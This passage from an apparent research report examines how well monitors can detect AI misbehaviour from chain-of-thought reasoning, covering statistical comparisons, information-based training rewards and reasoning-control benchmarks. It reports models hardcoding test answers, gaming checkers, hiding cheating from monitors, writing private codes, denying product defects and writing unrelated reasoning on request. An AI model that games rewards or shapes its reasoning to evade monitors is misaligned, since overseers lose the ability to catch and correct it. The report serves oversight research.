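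The true conditional information can be higher or lower. As Dai and colleagues note, a predictor's expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the KL divergence between the two. Write A for the inputs that both monitors have, E for the logs, and K for each monitor's divergence from the true probabilities. Then

gain = I(Y; E | A) + K(without logs) − K(with logs)

At one extreme, the logs add no information. The monitor without logs has a K of 0.09, the monitor with logs has a K of zero, and the logs only present known facts in a more readable form. Activations can produce this result when the text already determines them. At the other extreme, the monitor without logs is already ideal and the logs determine the answer in every case, but most of their content is encrypted. The logs then add 0.40 nats of information, of which the monitor with logs extracts only 0.09.

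The first monitor's loss gives an upper bound on the gain from the logs. The logs can't remove more uncertainty than the monitor has without them, which is at most 0.40 nats, or 0.58 bits. With that much uncertainty, an ideal monitor without the logs would err in at most 29% of cases, so the logs can't raise its accuracy by more than 29 points.

### Controls for the comparison

A gain of 0.09 nats means little if the monitor with the logs also had more training or a better prompt. Both monitors should start from the same model and have the same training cases, computing budget and number of tuning attempts. The overseer should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because two training runs can give different results even with the same inputs.

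Scoring both monitors on the same cases makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose each monitor's loss has a standard deviation of 0.6 nats across 2,000 held-out cases. If the monitors were scored on separate sets of that size, the 95% interval around the gain would be about ±0.037 nats. On the same cases, most of that variation cancels, because a hard case is hard for both. If the per-case difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.25 nats, the interval is about ±0.011 nats.

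These intervals are too narrow if many cases come from the same prompt. Bürger and colleagues handle a similar problem with a hierarchical bootstrap. They repeatedly resample the prompts, then the samples within each prompt, and recalculate the result each time. The spread of the results reflects chance variation both between prompts and within them.

A third monitor should receive a shuffled copy of the logs, in which each case has the log from another case with the same prompt. These logs have the right length and style but reveal nothing specific to the case. If this monitor has a loss of 0.38, only 0.07 nats of the gain comes from the content of the logs, and the rest probably comes from some side effect of training with longer inputs. If its loss is 0.43, the irrelevant text made its predictions worse, and measuring the gain from 0.43 would exaggerate the value of the logs. Reporting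 all three losses avoids both errors. Shuffling doesn't expose leaks, such as a log that contains the grader's verdict. The real logs would look extremely informative and the shuffled ones wouldn't, so someone has to check what each log records and when.

Log loss can also improve when detection doesn't. If the monitor without the logs is overconfident but ranks the cases as well as the monitor with them, it has the same ROC curve and a higher loss. A single confident mistake can also affect the comparison. If a monitor assigns the correct answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, its loss on that case is 9.2 nats, which adds 0.009 nats to the average over 1,000 cases, a tenth of the gain in this example.

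The overseer should therefore also compare true-positive rates at a fixed false-positive rate. For example, each monitor's threshold could be set to flag 1% of good cases. With 1,000 good cases, the threshold depends on the ten that look most suspicious, so comparing monitors reliably at low false-positive rates takes many more good cases than comparing their log loss.

### Testing for any information at all

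Sometimes the overseer only wants to know whether the new input adds anything to the reasoning Z that the monitor already has, that is, whether I(Y; E | Z) is greater than zero. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) study how many samples a test needs to distinguish zero from at least ε nats with a success rate of at least two-thirds, whatever the distribution. Repeating the test and taking a majority vote raises the success rate.

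Their test compares real cases with artificial ones, made by swapping the labels of two cases that have the same reasoning. The artificial cases have the same distribution as the real ones if the logs add no information about the label beyond the reasoning, and a different one otherwise. This resembles the shuffled control, but it requires cases with identical reasoning, so it can't use a chain of thought that occurs only once.

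The number of samples therefore depends on how many different values each variable can take. If all three variables have d values and ε is fixed, it grows as d^(7/4). For d = 100 this is about 3,200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, whereas learning the whole distribution takes on the order of d³, or a million. For a yes-or-no attribute, with d_E possible logs and d_Z possible chains of thought, the lower bound that Seyfried and colleagues prove is on the order of

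min{ (d_E·d_Z)^(3/4)/ε, (d_E·d_Z)^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) }

They conjecture that their own test is optimal, but have proved this only for some combinations of sizes.

Suppose the overseer sorts the reasoning into ten categories and reduces each log to one yes-or-no fact. By the formula, detecting 0.005 nats would take about 2,000 cases. A finding of "no information" from that many cases would be useful, because less than 0.005 nats limits the uplift to 5 points for any monitor that uses only those categories and that fact. If the reasoning and the logs were each sorted into 1,000 categories, detecting the same amount would take about 6 million cases.

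A test with this guarantee is impractical on raw text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible chains of thought only ten tokens long. Even if each log supplies only one yes-or-no fact, the formula gives about 10³⁴ cases. Real text is far from the worst case, since most strings of tokens are gibberish, but long chains of thought still almost never repeat exactly. The overseer has to compress the text into categories or a few features, or assume that similar texts behave alike.

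Compressing the logs can only hide information, but compressing the reasoning, or whatever else the monitor already has, can make the logs seem to add more or less information than they do. If the categories omit a sentence in which the model describes its hack, a log that records the hack will seem to add information that the full text already contained. In the file-deletion example, if the categories left out whether the agent deleted the file, the file records would wrongly seem to add no information.

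## Does information between reasoning and output predict what monitors catch?

An overseer who can run the monitored model can compute the probability it assigns to any output after any reasoning, so they don't have to compress text into categories. Anwar and colleagues use these probabilities to estimate I(O; Z | X), the information that the reasoning carries about the output once the prompt is known, and they reward models for increasing it. An earlier version, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, stated that successful monitoring "hinges on" this quantity. The 2026 version calls it necessary but not sufficient, because the information may concern details of the output unrelated to the attribute. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well it predicts detection.

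### Scoring an output under other reasoning

For each prompt x, the model writes K = 16 chains of thought and an output after each one. The estimator compares the probability of an output oᵢ after its own reasoning zᵢ with the average probability of the same output after all 16 chains of thought:

Îᵢ = ln [ π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) / ((1/K) Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x)) ]

Suppose a program has a probability of 0.6 after eight of the 16 chains of thought and almost zero after the other eight. The average is 0.3, so the ratio is 2 and the estimate is 0.69 nats. If the program has a probability of 0.6 after all 16, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero, because the program is equally likely after any of them.

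This is the InfoNCE estimator with every candidate taken from the same prompt and the model's own probability as the score. The true conditional probability is the best possible score, so there is no need to train a critic. The average of Î is therefore a lower bound on I(O; Z | X) and can't exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

Anwar and colleagues then divide each value by the number of tokens in the output, to avoid rewarding needlessly long outputs. Their reported figures are therefore in nats per token, which makes them hard to interpret. A figure of 0.030 would mean 2.7 nats for a 90-token program, almost the maximum, but only 0.3 nats for a 10-token one.

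### Three tasks with a built-in cheat

The main experiments trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a reward that the model could get by cheating:

- **Python.** These are the short problems with two visible tests and a hidden one. The cheat is to hardcode the visible answers.
- **Mathematics.** The problems are hard, and the checker accepts either the correct answer or any negative number. The model's instructions hint that negative answers earn more.
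- **Lean.** The model translates a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward requires only that the translation compiles, so the model can submit a trivial statement such as "True". A language model judges whether the translation is faithful.

The monitor, another 7-billion-parameter model, received the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. Anwar and colleagues compared five rewards. "Task" is the exploitable reward alone. "Task + monitor" adds a reward when the monitor flags nothing. The third adds the information estimate to both, and the fourth instead adds a reward when the monitor's verdict is correct, which requires the true labels. The fifth rewards only genuine success. The next table shows the results at the end of training, and its last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common label.

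| Task and reward | Estimate (nats per token) | Monitor accuracy | Outputs that cheat | Commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: task | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Python: task + monitor | 0.004 | 28.5% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Python: with information | 0.030 | 88.9% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Python: with true labels | 0.016 | 94.4% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Python: genuine success | 0.015 | 92.1% | 7.0% | 93.0% |
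| Maths: task | −0.116 | 31.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Maths: task + monitor | −0.160 | 6.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Maths: with information | 0.069 | 94.3% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Maths: with true labels | −0.010 | 94.4% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Maths: genuine success | −0.011 | 90.2% | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Lean: task | 0.019 | 16.0% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Lean: task + monitor | 0.023 | 0.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Lean: with information | 0.059 | 51.2% | 25.8% | 74.2% |
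| Lean: with true labels | 0.018 | 80.8% | 6.3% | 93.7% |
| Lean: genuine success | 0.019 | 78.7% | 7.2% | 92.8% |

Adding the information reward to the task and monitor rewards reduced cheating from 72% to 12% in Python, from 97% to 1% in mathematics and from 98% to 26% in Lean. Genuine success was less common than when the researchers rewarded it directly, at 71% against 78% in Python, 19% against 24% in mathematics, and 23% against 34% in Lean.

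The experiments also show that a model can learn to hide its cheating without being rewarded for hiding it. When trained with the task reward alone, the mathematics model wrote what looked like honest working and then submitted a negative number. The monitor classified 32% of outputs correctly when 99% were cheats, so it caught at most a third of the cheats.

### Accuracy against a constant guess

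The monitor is more accurate than a constant guess in only one of the fifteen rows, and by less than one percentage point. It may still have detected something, but accuracy alone can't show that it did.

The 92.5% accuracy in the first Python row could describe an excellent monitor or one that is worse than flagging at random, because only 4.3% of the outputs were honest programs. The monitor could have caught 92% of the cheats without flagging any honest programs, or caught 97% of the cheats while flagging every honest program.

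The improvement in mathematics, from 6.4% to 94.3%, is no better evidence that the monitor detects cheating. A monitor that flagged a random 5% of outputs would be 8% accurate when 96.9% of outputs are cheats and 94% accurate when 1.3% are. The improvement may therefore come entirely from the model cheating less often. Some of the low figures are informative, however. In Lean, 98.4% of outputs were cheats and accuracy was 0.8%, so the monitor missed at least 99% of the cheats.

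In Lean, the definition of cheating also differed between the monitor and the labels. The monitor's instructions were to excuse honest mistakes, but the labels marked any unfaithful translation that compiled as cheating. Even a perfect judge of the model's intentions would therefore score below 100%.

### Two quantities that fall together

Anwar and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the estimate and the monitor's accuracy moved together during training. The correlation is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and −1 if one always falls when the other rises.

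| Reward | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task + monitor | 0.93 | 0.87 | −0.10 |
| With information | 0.35 | 0.04 | −0.42 |

The high correlations in the first row may overstate how well information predicts detection. Both series were smoothed averages that drifted over hundreds of training steps, and two drifting series often correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. Correlations within windows of about 500 steps, which are less sensitive to long-term drift, averaged 0.84 in Python and 0.48 in mathematics.

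The spread of cheating could also have caused both declines. Once the model learns to evade the monitor, every additional cheat lowers the monitor's accuracy. The estimate may fall at the same time because the outputs become more alike. A hardcoded program depends on the two visible tests in the prompt, so it may be equally probable after any reasoning. A better test would compare the estimate with the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

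A low estimate does not necessarily mean concealment. In the first Python row, the estimate is almost zero, yet the monitor caught at least 92% of the cheats. The reasoning in one of that model's sample outputs plainly proposes to hardcode the results. In Lean, three rewards ended with nearly equal estimates of 0.018 or 0.019, but accuracy was 16%, 79% and 81%.

Correlations were much weaker with the information reward. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward keeps the reasoning informative under pressure from the monitor. The weaker correlations could also mean that the estimate becomes a worse indicator once a model is trained to increase it. Accuracy varied little in the Python and mathematics runs where cheating stayed low, so we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

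### Estimates below zero

Mutual information is never negative, and neither is the expected value of this estimator. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after one chain of thought and 0.2 after another. The average is 0.5, and the logs of the two probabilities divided by that average are 0.47 and −0.92. But the model produces this output four times as often after the first chain of thought, so the weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. The same argument applies to every output, so dividing by length can't make the average negative either.

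The mathematics results are nonetheless −0.116 and −0.160, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across three training runs. Each run's figure averages the last 100 training steps, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A mismatch between how the researchers drew the outputs and how they scored them could plausibly explain the results. They drew outputs at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, and calculated the probabilities with a separate program. If that program used the model's ordinary probabilities, the proof above and the guarantee of a lower bound would no longer apply.

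Whatever the cause, zero on this scale doesn't mean "no information". The rise from −0.160 to 0.069 may still show the direction of change, but not its size.

### Copied answers and private codes

A model could raise the estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning. In Python, the final models never copied the complete program. In mathematics, copying was common even when the researchers rewarded only genuine success (84%), because the working usually states the answer. It was slightly less common with the information reward (76%). In Lean, however, copying of the complete output rose from 0% to 53%.

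When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied text and reran the monitor, its accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on any task, so copying doesn't explain the accuracy figures. Copying may still explain part of the rise in the Lean estimate, which was three times as high with the information reward as with the reward for genuine success. The researchers regard the copies as drafts, since the model sometimes corrected them before answering. A complete draft would be very valuable to an ideal monitor, but the real monitor did worse than a constant guess even though it had one in about half of the cases.

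The researchers also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how its reasoning would earn rewards. When they told it that predictable answers scored well, the share of reasoning with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%, and the estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. When they explained the estimator and how to exploit it, the share was 26% and the estimate was 0.058. The researchers consider the effect on the estimate small, although the rise from 0.051 to 0.064 is an increase of about a quarter.

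A private code is a more serious problem, because the estimator uses the model's own probabilities and so counts a code that only the model can read as information. Anwar and colleagues ran the information reward five times in the equation-solving experiment, which rewarded a model for misleading the monitor. One model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out every step. Three still tried to mislead it and partly succeeded. The fifth wrote unreadable reasoning and had by far the highest information estimate, but it could no longer solve the equations. Scoring outputs with the monitor's probabilities instead would penalise such codes, but the researchers left this for future work.

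### Adding a constraint against private codes

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, October 2026) turned the estimate into a separate training stage that uses no task reward, labels or monitor. This stage changes the method in two ways.

In one change, the researchers cap the reward at the 75th percentile within each group of outputs for the same prompt, so the model gains nothing by making its most informative reasoning even more informative. On three sets of questions, this gave better scores than rewarding the average, both overall and for the worst of four chains of thought per question.

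The other change restricts how far the model can change its output after a given chain of thought. It keeps the average χ² divergence between the new output probabilities p and the original probabilities q, Σ (p − q)²/q, below a set limit. With a limit of 0.4, an output that originally followed some reasoning half the time can rise to about 82%, but one that followed it 1% of the time can rise only to about 7%. A new code in which familiar words lead to unfamiliar actions would quickly exceed the limit.

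Mutual information needs this constraint because it can be the same whether the reasoning is truthful or misleading. Suppose half of a model's outputs are cheats. If reasoning that describes a cheat always precedes a cheat, and innocent reasoning always precedes honest work, the reasoning carries 1 bit of information about cheating. If the model reverses the pattern, so that innocent reasoning always precedes a cheat, the reasoning still carries 1 bit. The constraint discourages a model from switching from the first pattern to the second. It would equally discourage a model that started with the second pattern from switching to the first, so it offers little protection against a code that already exists.

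### Error rates before and after

The follow-up reports true-positive and false-positive rates, which the first paper's main results lack. The starting Python model had learned to cheat while evading a monitor. The other model in the next table was a customer-support agent that had learned to deny known product defects. Its training documents also described a monitor that checked the agent's reasoning for evidence of concealment.

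| Model | Cheating or denial | Caught | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Python, information reward only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Python, with constraint of 0.4 | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 9.4% |
| Support, with constraint of 0.4 | 24.5% | 93.1% | 0.8% |

The monitor flagged the original Python model's honest programs more often than its cheats. After training with or without the constraint, the monitor's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by about 34 percentage points. The constrained model is still much easier to monitor when cheating is rare. If 1% of outputs were cheats and the error rates stayed the same, 9% of alarms would be correct with the constraint and 3% without it. The constrained model also solved 49% of problems, compared with 21% for the unconstrained model, though results without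 the constraint varied greatly between runs.

The monitor may have caught a larger share of cheats partly because those that remained were easier kinds to catch. For the support agent, Anwar and colleagues checked this by comparing only scenarios in which the agent sometimes denied a defect both before and after the training. The share caught still rose from 39% to 93%, which is the strongest evidence that the training made misbehaviour easier to detect, not just rarer. Without the constraint, the support agent stopped denying defects altogether, so the monitor had none to catch.

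Another experiment tested whether the Python model had changed the meaning of its reasoning. The original, cheating model wrote code from the constrained model's reasoning and solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. When the constrained model wrote the code itself, it solved 48.2%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from different reasoning, which the original model could already turn into correct code. The result is encouraging for monitoring, but it means that the training changed what the model did as well as what it revealed.

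### Shortened reasoning and activation probes

Developers often train models to reason more briefly because long reasoning is expensive. In the follow-up, a language model scored how complete and readable GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was on a set of graduate-level science questions. After 200 steps of training for brevity, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training on the information estimate then recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The recovery was 42% on a broad set of academic questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

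These gains are small in absolute terms, about 0.18 points on the science questions. Their size is also uncertain, because the retrained model scores only 3.47 in a separate table in the paper, slightly below the 3.48 reported for the shortened model. A high score also doesn't guarantee detection. In the first paper's mathematics task, the model trained to get past the monitor scored 3.27 out of 4 for completeness, but the monitor caught at most 7% of its cheats.

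Longer reasoning may account for some of the gains. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and in the first paper, models trained with the information reward produced reasoning 1.5 to 5 times as long as models rewarded for genuine success. Length alone doesn't make reasoning easy to monitor, though, since the longest reasoning in the Python experiments came from models that were hiding their cheating.

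The follow-up also applied the training to a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. The researchers stopped its reasoning at different points on potentially harmful requests and tried to predict whether the response would be unsafe. The predictors included a language model that read the text and a probe that read the activations at the last token. The next table gives their balanced accuracy before and after training.

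| Benchmark | Unsafe responses | Text monitor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, so a change in how often the model misbehaves can't by itself produce these gains. Prediction also improved on SORRY-Bench, where the rate of unsafe responses barely changed. Since the text determines these activations, the probe's lead over the text monitor shows that the monitor missed usable evidence in the text, perhaps because the probe had labeled training examples and the monitor didn't.

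### A training signal and a warning sign

The estimate has reasonably good support as a training signal, although all the experiments used deliberately constructed tasks or fairly small models. It needs no labels and doesn't depend on any particular monitor, so it gives the model no feedback about how to deceive one. Training on it does conflict with common advice, such as the recommendation in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers avoid training reasoning for any purpose except better outputs and actions. The equation-solving run illustrates the danger behind that advice, because rewarding informative reasoning there produced unreadable reasoning that no monitor could use.

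Making a model easier to monitor may also worsen its performance. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studies how models' language becomes strange as they train on tasks with checkable answers. Koller proves that limiting this drift also limits the model's expected reward, and infers that the most advanced models cannot become more monitorable during such training without performing worse. In the follow-up, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. For the model with shortened reasoning, it rose from 44% to 47% on the science questions. These results don't refute Koller's claim, because the follow-up's training took place after this kind of training and used tasks the model could already do.

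The estimate is less dependable as a warning sign. In the main Lean experiment, adding the monitor reward left the final estimate slightly higher while the monitor's accuracy fell from 16% to under 1%. A sudden fall in the estimate during training is a good reason to inspect the reasoning, as the Python and mathematics runs suggest, but a fall can also be harmless. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) links improved monitorability to less varied responses, and when outputs vary less, the reasoning can carry less information about them.

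The estimate can't serve as a detection ceiling because it is at best a lower bound and concerns the whole output rather than the attribute. The error rates from the follow-up are more useful. A monitor that catches 93.1% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 0.8% of the rest has a balanced accuracy of 96%, so the ceiling for that agent on those scenarios is at least about 96%. For the constrained Python model, the same calculation gives at least about 67%, and the true ceiling could be much higher.

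## How much does written reasoning reveal, and is it revealing less?

The customer-support agent had extra training to make its reasoning informative. Most models don't, so an overseer depends on what their reasoning reveals by default. Some tasks take more steps than a model can compute without writing, so we should expect its reasoning to reveal something. But in 2026 the amount that models can do without writing rose sharply, and at least one leading model became harder to monitor than its predecessor.

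### Why long reasoning must pass through text

Nearly all advanced language models are transformers, which send each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses only results from the layer below, for the same token or earlier ones. Results can get back to the bottom of the stack only through the token the model writes, which becomes an input on the next step. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations argue that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

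Suppose a model has 60 layers. If it must answer at once, no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 60 layers. If it first writes 1,000 tokens, a chain can pass through all the layers 1,001 times, for a total of about 60,000 layers. Researchers call the longest chain possible without readable text the model's opaque serial depth. A looped transformer increases this depth by sending each token through the same layers several times. With four loops, the limit in this example rises from 60 layers to 240.

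Serial depth limits the number of dependent steps but not the total amount of work. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair totals, and so on, takes only ten rounds. Some tasks that would take a person hours may need few dependent steps. Tokens can also help a model even when they contain no reasoning. Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, mentions an earlier finding that recent models answering without written reasoning do better at maths if they get filler tokens or repeated copies of the problem. The extra tokens probably help by giving the models more room for parallel work.

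The argument from depth also doesn't show that humans can read the text, since a model could in principle give its words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words much as people do, because the models learned language from human text. Their "externalized reasoning property" is the combined claim that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can understand it by default. Even if this property holds, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

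This argument implies that written reasoning gives a monitor usable information. If a model gets a maths problem right every time, the prompt alone determines its answer, and the reasoning adds no mutual information about the answer beyond what the prompt provides, however many steps it took. An ideal monitor could solve the problem itself, but a real one probably couldn't, and the written steps help it for the same reason they help the model.

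### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's necessity to think out loud, when it can't do the task otherwise, and its propensity to do so, when it writes down its reasoning without needing to. Propensity is the weaker basis for monitoring because a model may stop writing down optional reasoning if it learns that someone reads it, or if its developer penalises long reasoning.

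Necessity and propensity can apply to different parts of the same task. In the hardcoding example, finding whole numbers that satisfy an equation by a general method takes a series of steps, but copying two expected answers from the prompt takes almost none. A monitor that catches hardcoding from the reasoning therefore relies mostly on propensity. Necessity can still help indirectly. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing, a correct answer with no working suggests that it came from somewhere else.

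*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recounts that Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models in 2025 and found that reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation when tasks are hard enough, and that the models of the time struggled to evade monitors in such cases. It is an open question whether the worst harms need that much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many do, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without detection, but they expect that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

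### Legibility and coverage

Measuring detection directly requires test cases with known misbehaviour, so researchers also use proxies that are easier to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores written reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is how easily the person who asked the question could follow the text, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in it. A language model assigns the scores, and only to responses that answer hard questions correctly, since a correct answer implies that the necessary reasoning happened somewhere.

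The legibility and coverage scales are independent. A complete proof encoded in Base64, as a string of letters, digits and symbols, scores close to 0 for legibility but can score 4 for coverage. Clear text with only a few of the needed steps can score 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage. Reasoning in Chinese about an English question scores 0 for legibility, although many monitors could read it.

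The researchers checked the scorer by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Encoding or garbling the text cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting steps lowered coverage. Five leading models of 2025 then scored 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum on legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% on coverage. Scores this high make it hard to tell good models apart, but they would make a later decline easy to notice.

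Legibility isn't directly related to the detection ceiling. Base64 encoding, for example, is reversible, so it leaves the ceiling unchanged even though a monitor that can't decode the text does worse. Coverage is more closely related to the ceiling. If the text contains every step towards the output, little uncertainty about the output remains, and reading the reasoning is almost as good as reading the output. But the scorer checks for the steps that lead to a correct answer and doesn't deduct points if the text contradicts what the model finally did. A full, readable description of the Euclidean algorithm could therefore score 4 on both scales even if the model then hardcoded answers that pass the tests.

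Both kinds of mismatch have occurred. The mathematics model that Anwar and colleagues trained to get past its monitor scored well for completeness, but the monitor missed nearly all its cheats. Conversely, a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* points out that OpenAI's o3 was more monitorable at maximum effort than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though o3's reasoning was hard to read and Claude's was clear.

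### How much can a model do without writing?

Another proxy is the hardest task that a model can do without written reasoning. Researchers make the model answer immediately on tasks with known or estimated human completion times. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which it succeeds on half the tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and found a horizon of about three minutes for models like GPT-5.5, which has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Greenblatt found a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics, doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times for that result, so they are rough.

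GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was far above this trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with an outer range of 8 minutes to an hour, and cites UK AISI's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. An increase from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings, or about 2.3 to 3.7 years of progress at the earlier pace. The same researchers had forecast from data up to April 2026 that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

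Astra did especially well on tasks with many dependent steps, such as following a chain of references in which each entry gives the location of the next. According to the argument from serial depth, these tasks should be the hardest to do without written reasoning.

The exact figure depends partly on an assumption. Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite, which had too few long tasks to show where it fails. The researchers therefore added imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This assumption seems safe for tasks that take days, but less so for two-hour tasks. If Astra can do some of the two-hour tasks, its horizon is longer than the estimate.

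For a task within the horizon, the model may not need to write anything. Its written reasoning could then carry no information about the attribute, and even the best monitor that reads only the reasoning might do no better than guessing. The model can also complete some longer tasks without writing, because a 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a model with a 30-minute horizon would complete one in five two-hour tasks without writing, and about one in 17 eight-hour tasks. An overseer who needs the model to depend on writing in 99% of cases can count on that only for tasks much longer than the horizon.

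A time horizon also describes only one answer, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions. The agent can split a long plan into pieces that each need little reasoning, and store intermediate results in its commands and files. Its chain of thought would then reveal little, although a monitor that reads its actions might still see those results.

### Can a model control what it writes?

A model that can shape its reasoning at will could remove the incriminating parts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that tests this ability. Each task pairs a question or coding problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

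The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions it trained on, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI concluded that control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that nobody knew why it was low or whether it would stay low.

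Six months later the compliance rate was much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares chains of thought of similar length, because long ones are harder to control. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about how to write them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra could work through a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning.

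OpenAI may not have been the first to reach this level. According to *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any newer model. Nobody noticed when it came out because CoT-Control didn't exist yet.

Suppose a cheating model's reasoning looked exactly like an honest model's whenever the model succeeded in controlling it, and revealed the cheating whenever it failed. If control succeeded 16.1% of the time, the total variation distance between cheating and honest reasoning would be 0.839, and a monitor reading the reasoning could reach at most 92% balanced accuracy. At a success rate of 60.9%, the ceiling would be 70%. But no test shows that these success rates carry over to hiding cheating. Writing in lowercase removes no information about a cheat, so it would not make an ideal monitor less accurate.

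Some instructions do remove information from the written reasoning. In one of the system card's examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it still answered correctly. Recalling a name takes few dependent steps, so Astra didn't need the text to reach the answer and could write about anything. OpenAI found that the increase in control over written reasoning went together with the increase in what the model can do without writing. The two proxies therefore may not be separate warnings, since a model can choose what to write mainly when it doesn't need the text.

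OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task requires written reasoning. This suggests a limit on the model's ability to evade monitoring.

### What monitors caught

OpenAI also measured detection itself, using the test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which had found most earlier models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". A second model reads the reasoning and answers a question about what the first model did. Depending on the test, the question is whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, which steps the first model took, or whether its output has some property, such as cheating its tests. The score combines the true-positive and true-negative rates. Where it is the product of the two, a monitor that gets 90% on both scores 0.81, while one that flags at random has an expected score of at most 0.25.

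Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, although its actions alone were easier to judge. Most of the gap was because Astra wrote less and more often left its reasoning empty or nearly empty. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. That comparison measures how much a given amount of text reveals, but an overseer can read only what the model writes. When both models ran at medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and scored lower for monitorability in almost every environment.

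Empty chains of thought lower the maximum accuracy a monitor can reach. Suppose a monitor is right 95% of the time when there is reasoning to read, but 20% of chains of thought are empty, equally often in good and bad cases. If half the cases are bad and the prompt gives no clue, the monitor can only guess on the empty ones, and its overall accuracy falls to 86%. If chains of thought were empty more often in bad cases than in good ones, the monitor could treat emptiness as evidence of misbehaviour.

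Other parts of the gap look more like errors by the monitor. On coding tasks that were impossible to pass without cheating, Sol tended to describe its workaround openly as a way around a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modular code. Astra's reasoning still mentioned the workaround, but the monitor was less likely to treat it as a hack.

A set of health questions is harder to classify. Adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justifications in its reasoning seemed independent of the opinion, even when the reasoning was long. An ideal monitor that knew how often each justification follows each prompt might detect some influence, but a monitor that reads one justification at a time probably can't.

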